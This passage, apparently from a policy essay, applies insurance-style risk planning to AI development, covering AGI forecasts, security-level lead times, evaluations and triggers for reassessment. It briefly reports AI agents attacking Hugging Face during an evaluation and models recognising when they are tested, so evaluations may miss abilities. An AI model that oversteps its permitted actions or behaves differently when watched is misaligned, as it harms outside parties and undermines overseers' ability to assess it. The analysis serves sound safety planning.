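The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, presents four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rather than a single date. If progress stalls, AI still does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant. If it continues at the recent pace, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive work. The experts consider all four plausible and found little agreement on which is most likely.

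The table compares the median dates with plans of three and five years that start in January 2027.

| Source | Milestone | Median date | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | No | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | No | Yes |
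| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo (April) | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland (April) | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | No | Yes |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus | General AI | November 2030 | No | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Human-level cognitive work | None | – | In one scenario of four |

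A median date is a poor guide to what a risk assessment should include. An EU insurer must hold capital against losses with a one-in-200 (0.5%) chance of occurring in a given year. The panel's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 averages about 1.5% a year over the 13 years from 2027. The chance is probably lower in the early years, but it would have to be less than about a third of that average to fall below the insurers' standard. Even someone who agrees with the panel's median of 2050 therefore has reason to include AGI in a five-year plan.

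However, none of the milestones is itself a harm, and most of the panel's experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Harm can also come much earlier than these milestones, as Hugging Face found in July. The forecasts are most useful for harms that require very capable systems, such as losing control of automated research. They are of little use for predicting when a model will be good enough to help a criminal.

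### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of AI test results have tended to be too slow. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. If task length doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than six months, but the median expert expected this to take until 2030.

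Predictions of broader milestones have sometimes been too early. In July 2023 Metaculus expected weakly general AI in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than it had predicted in early 2020 (Lifeboat Foundation, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, 2023). January 2026 has passed, and the median prediction is now September 2027. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that actual progress was 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, its detailed scenario of rapid progress.

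These few cases suggest that AI does well on a given test sooner than people expect, but takes longer to meet a whole set of demands at once. They also show that forecast dates are unstable. In March 2026, the Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of forecasts, recorded a Metaculus median of September 2032 for general AI. By October the median was almost two years earlier. A company that matched its assessment horizon to the median would have had to change it within the year.

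Even if a company could identify the best forecaster on an expert panel, it would still get a wide range of dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasts of acceleration are also uncertain. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, or three times the usual pace, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is well below that, at 1.9 times the earlier pace, though the top of its range reaches three times.

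### How long protection takes

Security probably has the longest lead time of any measure a developer controls. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, researchers at RAND examined 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of protection. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers.

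Most developers are far from that. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies had almost finished level 2 and were moving to level 3. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve even a level 3 rating, because they are not yet secure against current AI agents.

Estimates of the time needed to reach security level 5 range from about two to five years. The March 2026 online edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets a target of 2028 or 2029. It focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies must plan these years ahead. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on an effective altruism forum, suggests that the work could take five years of research and development. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to speed up the work.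 These figures are all plans or guesses, since no company has reached this level.

Safeguards against misuse take less time. Anthropic switched on its protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. It had published information about the planned protections seven months earlier, in October 2024, and had first described this level of protection 20 months earlier, in September 2023. The lead time is probably between seven and 20 months, although Anthropic might have moved faster if the need had been more urgent. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, stressed how much effort these protections took.

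New evaluations can take about half a year to develop and may need replacing soon afterwards. METR's task set was too easy for the best model in May 2026, and METR added longer tasks in November. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar problem with its study of how much AI speeds up programmers. Many programmers now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on each task is harder to interpret.

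Even summarising other people's evidence takes time, so a yearly report can fall behind AI development. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the yearly international report now has interim updates. One update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), was published that November and covered safeguards and risk management.

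An outside review takes roughly ten weeks if a reviewer is available, judging by METR's work on Anthropic's Risk Reports. But Anthropic argues that wider review is not yet feasible because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up. Setting them up would probably take years, though there is too little evidence to estimate how many.

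With a review every six months, the condition H ≥ L + R gives the horizon that each measure needs.

| Measure | Lead time | Horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review, with a reviewer available | About 10 weeks | About 8 months |
| New set of test tasks | About 6 months | 12 months |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | 7–20 months | 13–26 months |
| Level 5 security | 2–5 years | 2½–5½ years |

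A horizon of five and a half years would therefore cover every measure in the table. This is only slightly longer than an insurer's usual planning period, which was far too short for the sea wall in the coastal town. Slow harms that require new laws or institutions still need a longer horizon.

An assessment period long enough to cover a harm may still not give a company enough time to prepare for it. If level 5 security takes two years, a company should have started in mid-2026 to have it in place by Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder. It can wait until mid-2028 to meet Lifland's date and until 2048 to meet the expert panel's date for AGI. If the work takes five years, the company should have started in mid-2023 for Kokotajlo's date and in mid-2025 for Lifland's, but it could still wait until 2045 for the panel's.

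A company that gives the earlier dates a reasonable chance should start securing its model weights now. If it starts twenty years early, it wastes money and makes its researchers' work needlessly harder, but if it starts two years late, it may lose a dangerous model to a thief and be unable to get the weights back. The forecasts would have to be much more certain than they are to justify waiting.

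### Several horizons at once

A developer can also rely less on any one forecast by using several horizons, with less precision further ahead, as EIOPA did for climate risk. To assess the next six months, it could test its current and nearly finished models in detail. For the next five years, it could use scenarios like the OECD's to decide on security, buildings and staff. A short narrative about the next fifteen or twenty years would cover slow harms, such as people losing influence over their governments.

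People can use the five-year scenarios to make some decisions without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Suppose level 5 security costs $2 billion and would prevent a theft that does $20 billion of damage, but only if AI progress continues or accelerates. The company should pay for it if it thinks those two scenarios together have more than a 10% chance. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and someone who expects it in 2030 could easily agree that the chance is that high.

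But scenarios can go out of date quickly. In the OECD's scenario of continued progress, AI does month-long professional tasks in 2030. If the length of software tasks AI can do, as measured by METR, doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to a working month in about 14 months, by the middle of 2027. The scenario may still be right, because METR's measure is narrower than the OECD's and requires only a 50% success rate. But a company that doesn't revise such a scenario for three years could be badly misled.

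A developer may also neglect the longest band. European insurers struggled to extend their scenarios past the planning period even after their supervisor asked them to. AI developers would have less data and no comparable supervisor, so their chapter on 2045 could easily be a few paragraphs that staff copy from one report to the next.

### The ORSA rerun rule and new models

A company can reassess its risks when something changes instead of on a set date. Solvency II requires insurers to repeat their ORSA without delay after any significant change in their risk profile, meaning the risks they are exposed to and how large they are. Article 45 does not list these changes, so each insurer sets its own triggers.

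The coastal insurer would probably have to repeat its ORSA if it bought a rival's mortgages or lost its main reinsurer. A flood of the kind it had already allowed for might cost it more than either, but would not necessarily require a new ORSA, because the insurer would face much the same risks afterwards.

A much more capable AI model would be a significant change by any reasonable reading, but the assessment is hard to time. An insurer that plans to buy a rival can work out the effects before it signs, whereas a developer discovers much of what a model can do only by testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so an assessment at release would have come too late. To be useful, the rule would have to require one assessment before employees or automated tests give a new model access to real tools, and a second once the test results are in.

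A company also has to decide which earlier model to compare a new one with. If each model is 10% more capable than the last and a 50% improvement triggers a full assessment, comparing each model with the previous one will never trigger an assessment, but comparing it with the last fully assessed model will do so at the fifth release, when the total improvement reaches 61%. Under its policy, Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing a new model with those in its earlier published analyses.

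"Without delay" would be hard to follow literally, because Anthropic finishes new models too quickly to write a 186-page Risk Report for each one. A more practical approach would be to write a brief account of what has changed before the model is in wide use, and complete the full assessment later.

The insurers' rule is broader than a capability trigger because it also covers changes in a firm's risks that happen while its own products stay the same. A developer's risks change if a competitor publishes the weights of a similar model, or if attackers find a way round a safeguard that several companies use. A rule that only tracks the abilities of a company's own models would miss both changes.

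Capability triggers also depend on tests that can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people asked them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. Models have also become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so an evaluation may miss a dangerous ability.

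Companies may also avoid declaring that a model has reached a threshold if the declaration could lead to a pause, as it could under Anthropic's old policy. When the ORSA rule is triggered, the insurer only has to do another assessment. A trigger like that gives a company much less reason to avoid acknowledging that it has been met, but it also puts far less pressure on the company to act on what it finds.

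Finally, a trigger shortens only the review interval. In the earlier example with nine months' warning, the safeguard that takes twelve months to prepare would still be three months late.

### Starting before the threshold

To gain those three months, the company has to begin while its models are still well below the dangerous level. If task length doubles every d months, the margin must cover all the progress that the company's models will make during the review interval and the lead time. The company should therefore start when its models' task length is the dangerous level divided by

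2^((L + R)/d).

If a safeguard takes twelve months to build, reviews happen every six months, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, the divisor is about 23. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 hours. The company should then start building the safeguard when its models can do tasks that take a person about seven hours. With the seven-month doubling time used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the divisor is about six and the starting point is 28 hours. A company that plans for the slower rate when progress is faster will start much too late.

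For security that takes five years to put in place, the divisor is about 93,000, so the company should have started when AI could do tasks that take six or seven seconds. AI could already do tasks of a few seconds in 2019. A capability margin is no use for a project that long, so the company would do better to choose a start date and keep to it.

Margins also cost money when the danger turns out to be further away than expected. The international report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. A company has the same problem, and its competitors may not keep any margin at all.

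A company can also abandon a margin when it becomes inconvenient. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, Karnofsky pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise its policy. If only the company enforces a margin, it is therefore most likely to drop it when progress is fast and competition is intense, which is when the margin would be most useful.

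### Working backwards from a failure

Another method is reverse stress testing, in which a company starts with a disaster and works out what would have to happen first. The coastal insurer might start with a loss of €138 million on its mortgages. For that to happen, reinsurers must leave, houses must lose their value, and the insurer must hold many long-term loans at the time. The insurer controls only the loans, and it can limit them without predicting whether reinsurers will leave in year 23 or year 46.

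An AI developer could start by assessing the risk that a foreign government steals a model that helps people make biological weapons. For this to happen, the model must have that ability, and the thieves must find a way in and copy the weights before anyone stops them. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights already provides much of the analysis. The developer can estimate how long it would take to close off each one and work first on those that would take longest, without forecasting when a theft would happen.

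The same approach might have helped before the July attack. A company that imagined its agents breaking into another organisation during a test would have asked whether the test environment was sealed off and who was monitoring it. But the right disaster is easier to choose in hindsight than in advance, when a company has to choose from a very long list and will probably pick disasters like those it has already heard about.

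The method is also less suitable for slow harms. If people gradually lose influence over their governments, there may be no obvious date from which to work backwards. A company could instead pick a measurable sign, such as AI systems making most major corporate decisions, but people would disagree about whether that was a disaster.

An insurer choosing which failure to assess naturally starts with its own insolvency. An AI developer that started with its own bankruptcy could leave out any disaster that would mainly hurt other people. Regulators would therefore have to specify some of the failures themselves, or at least require companies to include harm to outsiders.
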